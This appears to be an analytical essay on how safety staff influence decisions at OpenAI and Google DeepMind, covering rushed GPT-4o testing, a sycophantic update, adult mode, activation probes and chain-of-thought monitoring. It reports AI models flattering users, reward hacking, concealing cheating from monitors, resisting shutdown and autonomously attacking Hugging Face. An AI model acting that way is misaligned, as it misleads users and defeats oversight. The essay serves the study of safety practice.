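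In April 2026 the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz alleged in the New Yorker that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in 2022 against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. Microsoft reportedly ran the test on people in India who used its Bing search engine, without telling them. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarised the New Yorker investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

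Some test almost certainly took place. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated a public trial of the Bing chatbot to November 2022, and Semafor noted in February 2023 that Microsoft had not at first revealed it. Neither outlet established whether the board had approved the trial. The allegation that it had not rests on the New Yorker's reporting, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, treated as confirming an anecdote already circulating. Microsoft's statement that it put GPT-4 through the review process doesn't contradict the allegation, because the board could have reviewed the model after the Indian test and before the wider release.

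If the allegation is right, OpenAI had a formal review process and still could not stop its partner, Microsoft, because a review board can only review what somebody brings to it. Microsoft also apparently failed to act on a warning from the trial. Windows Central found that users in India had already documented problems similar to those that made headlines in February 2023, when the chatbot behaved so erratically in long conversations that Microsoft limited them to five turns.

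### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI tested its next flagship model, GPT-4o, under much more time pressure. The launch on 13 May 2024 was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted in late 2023. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week.

Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet the launch date its leaders had chosen. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Employees complained, but OpenAI did not change the date.

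Employees objected to the procedure more than the model. They expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of the Post's sources said that the tests had found anything dangerous, but they were dismayed that the company treated its new safety protocol as an afterthought. That matters even if the model was harmless, because a company that has already planned the launch party is likely to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

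OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published months after the launch, lists dozens of outside red teamers. This list supports her point about external testing but doesn't address the complaint, which was about the tests for catastrophic risk.

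A member of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, defended the company more candidly. He said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach. He told the Post that in April, when he realised that time would be short, he went to the company's leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

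The team then rehearsed for several weeks so that it could start as soon as the model was ready. It booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

The team had no right to demand the fallback and got it by asking early, in April. An executive who has promised a launch on 13 May will be very reluctant to cancel it on 10 May, but may be quite willing to switch to an older version. Agreeing on the fallback in advance made it much easier for the team's leaders to act on bad news in May.

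The team's approach was weak because the team accepted the deadline. The fallback could only help with problems that appeared within a week, and only if someone recognised the problem, explained it to a hurried advisory panel, and persuaded the leadership to act. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future but didn't specify how many weeks, so employees facing another rushed launch would have had little basis for holding it to that promise.

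### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI kept retraining GPT-4o after the launch, and by May 2025 it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. One of them made the model far too flattering. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users by then, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, brief explanation of the problem.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a much fuller account. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions. It might, for example, have warmly encouraged a user who had decided to stop taking their medication.

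The fault probably came from the reward signals OpenAI used in reinforcement learning. The score for each answer combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on OpenAI's main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.6 to 5.4. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened, and that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the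 main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Why the testers lost

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. Staff ran standard sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. They also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly tested for harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

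Results on the standard questions were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned this work into a launch test.

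The company therefore had to weigh good test results against testers' vague unease, and it went with the results. It later called this "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measurements. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) similarly thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests override the vibe checks.

The A/B test was a particularly poor way to evaluate this update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers, and the test measured the same thing. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good. The testers were the only people in the process judging the model on something else, so their doubts deserved more weight than vague doubts usually do.

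The decision looks worse in hindsight than it could have looked at the time. Experienced testers may well find something slightly off in most new models, and OpenAI has not published how often their doubts turn out to be right. Suppose they doubted ten of twenty updates, and two of those ten were harmful. Blocking all ten would delay eight good updates to prevent two bad ones. That still seems worthwhile if each delay lasts a week and hundreds of millions of people use the product, but a product manager could reasonably hesitate.

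Short of blocking the update, OpenAI could also have asked the testers to spend two more days working out what bothered them. Sycophancy is fairly easy to test for once somebody suspects it. A tester can give the model a bad plan, claim it as their own, and see whether the model judges it more favorably than if someone else had written it. OpenAI's account describes only a choice between launching and withholding the update.

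### The withdrawal and the new launch rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

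OpenAI decided on the withdrawal because of what happened after the launch, not because of the testers' warning. It would very probably have done the same if the testers had said nothing. Their warning mattered later, when the company had to explain why it had missed the problem and found that some of its own people had noticed something.

The new rules gave people like them a stronger position. OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, but it said it would now explain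 even small updates and their known limitations.

This is among the clearest concessions to qualitative judgement by a frontier AI company. It is credible because OpenAI was criticising its own decision, although the mistake was already obvious to the public by then. The testers still have no veto, and OpenAI did not specify how many of them must object, how strongly, or which executive decides whether a feeling is serious enough. OpenAI has since held back an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026), but there is no public example of it blocking a launch because testers disliked how a model felt.

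A longer testing period in May 2024 would not have prevented any of this. The Preparedness tests that staff had to rush check for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, and a model can pass them all while encouraging a lonely person's harmful ideas. OpenAI admitted that it had not seen as many people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier.

### The objections to ChatGPT's adult mode

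The company faced the same kind of risk again six months later, when Altman announced on X on 14 October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, a feature that soon became known as adult mode. He gave his employees no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Many of them were frustrated, partly because the company had introduced a council of outside experts on technology and mental health only hours earlier. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's job as advising, asking questions and helping define healthy use of AI.

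Critics of the announcement included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described Altman's response as defiant in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. Altman made a serious argument that adults should be able to decide for themselves what they read. According to the Journal, he had also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

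OpenAI briefed the council on its plans in January 2026. All eight members opposed them, according to the Journal's reporting, which Engadget summarized in *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access adult mode. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

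Employees also warned that users might use the feature compulsively, drift towards increasingly extreme material, or withdraw from real relationships. OpenAI was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of sexual abuse. Its system for estimating users' ages at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have opened the feature to about 12 million of them. Perhaps most would never have tried it, but the harm would have been serious even if only a small share had.

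The most senior known opponent of ChatGPT's "adult mode" was Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy. The company dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence. OpenAI reportedly told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*), an allegation she called "absolutely false". Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, called the affair "shady".

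The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Both articles relied on a single Wall Street Journal report, so they don't confirm each other. Her opposition came before her dismissal, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was the cause. No public evidence establishes that OpenAI's stated reason was true either. Whatever the reason, the dismissal may have discouraged other employees who had doubts about adult mode that January, because they could see that its best-placed critic had just lost her job but could not find out why.

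### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch but insisted that the feature was still coming. It said that it wanted to focus on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. By 26 March it had put the plan on hold indefinitely, as the Financial Times first reported. According to the Agence France-Presse story *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), the company said it wanted to research the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment before deciding.

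The Financial Times reported that some employees had asked whether the planned adult chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. One senior employee reportedly resigned over it (Tech Edition, *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*). Investors objected too, because they thought the possible revenue didn't justify the risk to the company's reputation.

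The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) credited all three groups in its headline, but it also reported good reason to doubt that they were decisive. OpenAI shut down its Sora video app the same week, as part of an effort to drop side projects. The company also faced lawsuits from families who blamed ChatGPT for harm to teenagers, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children. OpenAI's chief executive could have decided that it was a bad time to launch an erotic chatbot even if the council's opinion had carried no weight.

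The council's objection was clearly not enough by itself, because OpenAI heard it in January and carried on. Between January and late March, the investors' doubts, the age-checking errors and the drive to cut side projects all influenced the decision, and the public record does not show which came first or mattered most. The advisers and staff probably had some influence, since the reason OpenAI eventually gave, the unknown effects of emotional attachment, was very close to the council's first objection. If the company had only wanted to save engineers' time, it could have given that as its only reason.

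*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, September 2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content. OpenAI has never renounced the feature. If its age checks improve and its investors become less concerned, the people who opposed adult mode may have to win the argument again, this time without Beiermeister.

### Judgement against a deadline or a score

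Experts who are worried about a launch have trouble overriding favorable metrics, partly for good reasons. Executives can compare this month's A/B result with last month's, but they can't easily compare one tester's unease with another's. They also know that some people object to everything. If OpenAI blocked every launch that made somebody uncomfortable, it would release very little, and its staff would soon keep quiet about small doubts.

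But companies usually measure what they already wanted to know. OpenAI tracked whether users liked its models long before it tested whether the models flattered them, and it could forecast the revenue from erotica far more easily than the harm from emotional dependence. The first evidence of a new kind of harm will therefore tend to be somebody's impression. If a company waits for a metric before taking that impression seriously, the metric will often come from customers after the model has been released.

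The adult mode dispute suggests that making an objection more precise helps, but less than researchers might hope. The testers in April 2025 could only say that something felt wrong. The council named the harm, explained how it would happen, and was unanimous, but OpenAI still told the council that it would proceed. The 12% error rate was probably harder to dismiss. Altman could disagree with the council about what adults should be free to do, but he had promised to keep children out, and with that error rate the company could not yet do so.

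Deadlines do a different kind of damage, because they take away the time a researcher needs to turn an impression into evidence. Lauren Kahn could return to GPT-4 and check whether its answers had improved, but a tester who had a bad feeling about GPT-4o in the second week of May 2024 had only a few days to find evidence for it. The Preparedness team handled this as well as anyone could have by negotiating the fallback in April. A team in the same position today might also ask at that meeting for a written agreement on what result would be alarming enough to trigger the fallback.

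How much a company should defer to unproven doubts also depends on whether it can undo the launch. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, so releasing the update and watching it closely was at least defensible, although the rollback couldn't undo the advice the model had given that weekend. Taking the same approach with adult mode would have been much harder to defend, because if users had fallen in love with the chatbot before OpenAI changed its mind, withdrawing it could have hurt the people the council was worried about.

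## How Google DeepMind's safety team gets its methods adopted

Much of a safety team's influence is more routine than the disputes over OpenAI's launches, which became public because somebody complained or something went wrong. Safety staff at Google DeepMind try to get their methods into the company's Gemini models through tests, meetings and finished code.

Two members of Google DeepMind's safety team have described in unusual detail how the team gets its methods adopted. Rohin Shah heads the AGI safety and alignment team, and Neel Nanda, who reports to him, runs the group for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Both gave long interviews to Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda in July 2025 and Shah that December. They were describing their own jobs, and Shah stressed that he was not speaking for Google.

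### Advice without a veto

Shah's team can't veto the training or release of a dangerous model. He told 80,000 Hours that the team's role is advisory, and that if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagreed with its recommendation, Pichai's decision would stand. When Shah thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she recommends against the launch to the next level of management.

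Dragan's position makes this route stronger than it sounds. She started as head of safety and became a co-leader of Gemini's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. Her warnings are harder to dismiss because she helps build the product. But she also has her own reasons to want Gemini finished, and Shah did not mention another route for cases where she disagrees with him.

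Shah disliked the question about a veto because he thought it treated the safety team as the company's adversary. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. That is sensible for someone who needs the same colleagues' help every week, but it only works if the decision-makers act on what they hear. Neither man described a case in which executives had to decide whether to launch despite the team's opposition.

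Shah said the team can also push back only so far when it needs more time for testing, because launch schedules matter so much. He would rather run most tests for dangerous abilities on a schedule separate from launches. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, the company might set its alert threshold at 60. If last month's version scored 45, the new one is very unlikely to have reached 80, so nobody has to rush a test in launch week the way OpenAI's staff did with GPT-4o.

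This depends on abilities improving steadily, and Shah thinks they do. He made an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, since a small change in post-training can alter it a lot. Google DeepMind therefore tests some behaviors before every launch, such as whether the model will help write a suicide note. Shah said bad enough results would stop the launch.

### Getting a change into Gemini

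Shah mostly blames engineering when good ideas get stuck. Gemini is a single set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and it has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly, speaking many languages and behaving safely. A change that improves safety can damage something nobody thought to check. The team knows of many useful changes but can make only a few at a time. Shah advised outsiders to treat the company as if it were apathetic, and to show exactly what it should do and why nothing else would suffer.

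According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a frontier model want to know whether a method solves a problem they care about, what side effects it has, how much it adds to running costs, and how much work it takes to install. Academic papers often neglect the side effects. For example, a filter might catch 95% of requests for help with hacking but also block 1% of harmless prompts. If users send ten million harmless prompts a day, the filter will block 100,000 of them, and the product team will probably reject it.

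Even when a method needs almost no computing power, installing it can be the hardest part. Nanda's hypothetical example was "Golden Rule Gemini", in which researchers find the concept of being ethical inside the model and strengthen it. The mathematics is trivial, but somebody has to add a step to highly optimised code that many other teams use, and each of those teams must then work out whether the change could break its product. A new model architecture would need agreement from even more people, including those who run pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A filter that only reads the model's finished text meets much less resistance.

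A method usually starts within the safety team, which has considerable freedom to choose its research. The researchers test it on Gemini, using evaluations that outsiders may not have, and measure its false alarms and cost. A few senior people then make the case for it to the teams whose systems would change. Nanda said it helps enormously if the safety team has already written the code, because busy engineers will accept a finished change more readily than a request to build one.

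This is why Shah said the main difficulty had become implementation, which Wiblin summarised as getting the obvious useful thing into a complicated organisation rather than finding the ideal approach. Over the previous year or two, the team had needed more people to do this work and relatively fewer who wanted to find the best method and write a paper about it. Software engineering became more important in hiring. Google DeepMind's security team was also recruiting engineers for AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers.

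Shah's claim applies to the problems his team has chosen, which are usually three months to five years away. He did not claim to know how to align a superintelligence, and thought it would be hubris to try to solve every such problem in advance. OpenAI's Superalignment team had attempted something closer to that, and needed a large share of the company's chips. Shah's team may get more of what it wants partly because it asks for fewer resources.

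### A cheap monitor for hacking requests

The clearest example of an adopted method is the probe, which Nanda called simple, boring and effective. As a language model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers known as activations. A probe is a very small model that uses those numbers to estimate whether, for example, the user wants help with a cyberattack. A company could instead have a second language model check every prompt, but this might double its running costs. Gemini produces the activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little to the cost.

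Probes can also catch some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a jailbroken model often still represents the request as harmful internally, even as it answers helpfully. A probe can detect this before the model replies.

Turning the idea into a product took more work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Shah and Nanda, tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers chose hacking as the test case because attackers' requests look very similar to those of security staff and fairly similar to ordinary programming questions, which makes false alarms hard to avoid.

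Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A basic probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. Suppose an attacker hides 20 malicious tokens, each scoring 10, among 20,000 harmless tokens scoring zero. The average is about 0.01, so the probe misses the attack. One of the new designs uses the highest scores instead, so the harmless text can't dilute them. The researchers could have trained probes on long prompts, but that would have raised the training cost more than tenfold.

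They also combined the probe with a language model. The probe's score settles a case when it is very high or very low, and uncertain cases go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. When the researchers set the probe's threshold, they gave the most weight to false alarms, which a product team would complain about first.

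Kramár and colleagues reported that their findings informed Google's subsequent deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The probes suited the company because they took little compute and left Gemini's weights unchanged. However, the new designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one works. This serious weakness matters more as the models improve, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, advertised that model's cybersecurity abilities as state of the art.

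Google might have built a monitor like this without a safety team, because it has its own reasons to keep criminals from using Gemini. Nanda answers that a company that waits until a problem is urgent will fix it in a hurry, usually by adding more training examples. The safety team can prepare something better in advance.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework helped create demand for that preparation. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the framework's early warning for hacking ability, and Nanda said this produced a lot of energy for developing protections before the model reached the next threshold, an effect he called a managed crisis. The probes are consistent with this account, though the company also had a commercial reason to adopt them. The safety staff most likely improved the monitor and got it into use sooner, which is a smaller achievement than persuading Google to act against its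 interests.

### Methods that did not get in, or have not yet

Adding examples to post-training is one of the easier changes to request, but it can still fail late. Shah said that a new dataset sometimes makes the model worse at something unrelated, and the team then can't use it.

MONA, a more ambitious method, was still a research result when Shah discussed it. It addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in reinforcement learning by cheating. For example, a model that must write tests for a program and then the program itself could write very easy tests, followed by bad code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the whole sequence, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, an overseer scores the tests on how useful they look at that point, and the code's later success doesn't affect that score. The model then has no reason to plan the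 trick, even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

Shah said companies might "plausibly" use MONA in frontier models. He thought it might even improve current models, but his team's paper had not tested this, and MONA would require far more human judgement during training. It could also stop a model from learning brilliant moves that its overseer doesn't understand. MONA is probably much harder to adopt than a probe, which can run alongside a finished Gemini, because it would change how Google trains the model. But long reinforcement learning tasks were also new in 2025, and Shah was unsure how serious this kind of cheating had become.

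### Persuading colleagues and choosing disputes

Nanda thinks a safety researcher can have a lot of influence as a trusted, neutral technical adviser, one who tells colleagues when a fear is exaggerated so that they take real concerns seriously. He credited Shah with moving the company in safer directions largely in this way. Most of the team never advises like this. They run the experiments, lower the methods' costs and write the code that a few senior people use to make the case.

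He also looks for allies who want the same method for different reasons. For example, a product team may want to monitor a model's chain of thought because a coding assistant that cheats is a bad product. The safety team can support that project and, once the monitoring system exists and its owners know what it takes to run, ask for a small addition aimed at more dangerous behaviour.

Arguments alone seem to have changed few minds at Google DeepMind. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023), Shah described a wide range of opinion there. The company used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their views on safety. Shah recalled that every answer but one cited an improvement in AI's abilities, such as GPT-4. His account is believable partly because it doesn't flatter his own team. It also fits Nanda's emphasis on preparation, since a team that can't persuade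 its colleagues to worry can still have a method ready for when a new model worries them.

Shah argues for work that he thinks makes models safer, and refuses requests whose main purpose is to show outsiders that the company cares. He also said that Google DeepMind had not tried to stop jailbreaks a year or two earlier, because its models were too weak for misuse to be much of a concern. The company started trying once the models became more capable.

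That patience may have preserved the team's credibility for more important disputes. But a team that had gradually learned to want whatever the company was ready to give would probably have shown the same patience. Nanda acknowledged that he finds it somewhat hard to hold a very different view from the people around him and has to make an effort. His group gave up on fully understanding models and turned to methods it can test on current ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he gave good scientific reasons for the change, but the new research is also easier for a company to use.

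### What outsiders can check

Google's published safety reports offer some check on this account, but its record of publishing them in early 2025 was poor. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a model card, the company's equivalent of a system card. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had promised this kind of disclosure at a summit in Seoul the year before. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but they had still not appeared a week later. Google DeepMind eventually published a card covering both the March version and one from May.

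The delay counts against Shah's claim that Google's statements are easier to trust than its rivals' because the company is so careful about what it promises. Google was late even though publishing a model card is far easier than changing Gemini. The delay doesn't show that anyone skipped a test.

Google has since published safety information closer to release. The safety report for Gemini 3 Pro came out at about the same time as the model, in November 2025. A small group of cybersecurity partners first got access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*), and the company set out its approach to safety on 13 October (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A two-week gap is much easier to defend when only a few partners have the model.

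The content of the reports is still in dispute. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accused Google DeepMind of obscuring inconvenient results in the Gemini 3 Pro report. He objected that the company had treated the model's use of a shortcut in a hacking test as reassuring. Shah replied that the evaluators had counted the shortcut as a success, which raised the model's danger score, and he had the better argument on this point.

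Shah was less convincing about a second hacking test, which had helped the company conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was below its danger threshold. The report gave no figures for it. Shah said that the test was good enough to support the decision but still changing too much to publish in detail. That may well be true, but readers have only the company's word for the result. Mowshowitz also suspected that the standard for dangerous help with weapons rose whenever the models got better. Shah said that the evaluators had improved their methods, and conceded that outsiders can't easily tell better methods from a loosened standard.

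This reflects a disagreement about what the reports are for. Shah regards them as a formal statement that the company has judged a model safe, and would leave the detailed checking to outside auditors who can see the test questions and how staff graded the answers. Critics want the reports themselves to reveal when a company is hiding a problem. Shah is probably right that an auditor would learn more than a reader of any public report, but until auditors have that access, the public must rely mostly on the reports. The company's written rules don't make up for that missing access. An outside analysis of the April 2026 rules, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praised the stronger security standard but found the new governance section thin and external accountability limited.

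Some evidence supports Shah's account of a team that gets practical measures adopted. In December 2025 he predicted that Google DeepMind would probably come to rely on AI control to argue, at least internally, that Gemini was safe from misalignment. Ten months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included AI control among the company's safety measures, with a section on monitoring and prevention. Neither Shah nor Nanda gave a figure for how often executives have rejected the team's advice, which an outsider would also need to know to judge how much say the team has when it disagrees with them.

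## The agreement not to train models to hide their reasoning

Probes suited Google partly because they did not require changes to Gemini's training. Safety researchers at several companies have also tried to influence training, by persuading developers not to reward a model for making its chain of thought look harmless. Rival companies adopted this rule, and people sometimes call it an agreement, although there is no public record of the companies signing one. They mostly followed it, apart from some accidents, but following it did not stop OpenAI's newest model from becoming harder to monitor in 2026.

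### What a chain of thought gives away

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer or act, and on hard tasks they usually have to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. A Transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token. If the limit is 100 steps and a task takes 300, the model has to write down at least two intermediate results and read them back. It usually writes them in ordinary language because it first learned from human text.

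A second AI model can read a model's written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. This helps because models that exploit a flaw in a training task often write openly that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

Reading a model's chain of thought can also clear it of suspicion. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that seemed to resist being shut down while solving maths problems. A colleague read its chain of thought and found that it was only trying to finish the task. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting.

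Investigators again relied on chains of thought after several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who led an inquiry into the attack for the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that losing the chains of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

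A harmless-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence, because a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Anthropic's interpretability tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, although it didn't write this anywhere, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Some dangerous actions may also need very little reasoning.

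### Why penalising bad thoughts backfires

In reinforcement learning, a developer can score a model only on its results. The model then gains nothing by keeping a bad plan out of its chain of thought. If the developer also scores the reasoning, the model can earn a higher score by hiding the plan.

Suppose a model earns 10 points when its program passes a set of tests. Honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, so they earn 4 points on average, while cheating always earns 10. The developer notices the model planning to cheat in its reasoning and starts deducting 5 points whenever such plans appear there. Cheating openly now earns 5 points, which is still more than honest attempts earn on average, and cheating without mentioning it earns 10. Training therefore pushes the model to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

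These numbers are invented, but OpenAI saw the same pattern in an experiment it published in March 2025. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues had one model monitor another during reinforcement learning. The monitor caught more cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions. The researchers then trained the monitored model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag. With enough pressure, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

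This result means that safety staff need some restraint. Penalising a model for planning something bad in its reasoning may remove the warning without changing what the model does, even though a researcher who sees such a plan naturally wants to penalise it.

The rule is also harder to keep than it sounds because, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out, a company's training can shape the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the model to give nicer answers may also make its reasoning nicer. If people see the reasoning while they rate answers, it may affect their ratings.

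There is also a serious safety argument against the agreement. Under process supervision, a developer rewards good reasoning steps as well as good results, which might teach a model to think in safer ways. Korbak and colleagues thought this was plausible, though far from clear, and warned that a firm promise never to train the chain of thought could rule out a better approach.

### How the finding became a norm

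OpenAI was following a version of the rule before it published the experiment. *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's website by Jakub Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, describes the rule's origins. He wrote that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users because the company would sooner or later come under pressure to clean it up if customers could read it. Hiding it also made it harder for competitors to train their own models on it, but he said this was the secondary reason.

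Korbak and colleagues took the idea to the rest of the industry in their July 2025 paper. Of its 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Others came from Meta, Amazon, universities, the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood. Sutskever and Schulman, who had left OpenAI by then, endorsed the paper, along with Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

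Neither lead author worked at a frontier AI company at the time. Tomek Korbak was at the AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI later hired both and dismissed them around the start of October 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Some of the paper's co-authors were unusually senior, including Pachocki, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, and Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. This makes the paper a poor example of researchers without authority winning over executives, since some of the people who would have to follow its advice had helped write it. But they all signed as individuals, and the paper did not commit any company to anything.

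Its requests were also fairly mild. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. If it chose a new architecture that made the reasoning unreadable, it should explain that decision in the system card. The researchers accepted that a company might sometimes give up a little monitorability for a large gain in alignment. They made no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought, because showing it could lead companies to train it to look safe.

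The companies then took up much of this. In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said he was glad that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability. In December, OpenAI released a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* and studied how monitorability changed as it trained models for longer or gave them more time to think. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* had already urged other developers to preserve readable reasoning.

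In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, turned the paper's ideas into recommended norms. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advised developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long problems. Both recommendations began with "all else equal", and the Forum added that other considerations might override them. That wording probably made the norms easier for companies to accept, but the condition is rarely met when one design is much cheaper to run than another.

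### Accidental breaches

The companies' first known failures to follow the rule were software errors. During reinforcement learning, a model called a grader often reads a transcript of each attempt and helps score it. If the software gives the grader the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, the reasoning can affect the score even though nobody chose to reward it.

Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, which could have taught the model to tidy up its reasoning. The company disclosed errors in its training and monitoring in a risk report published alongside the model in April 2026. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* said this was at least the company's second such incident and argued that much more powerful models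 would require far more careful development.

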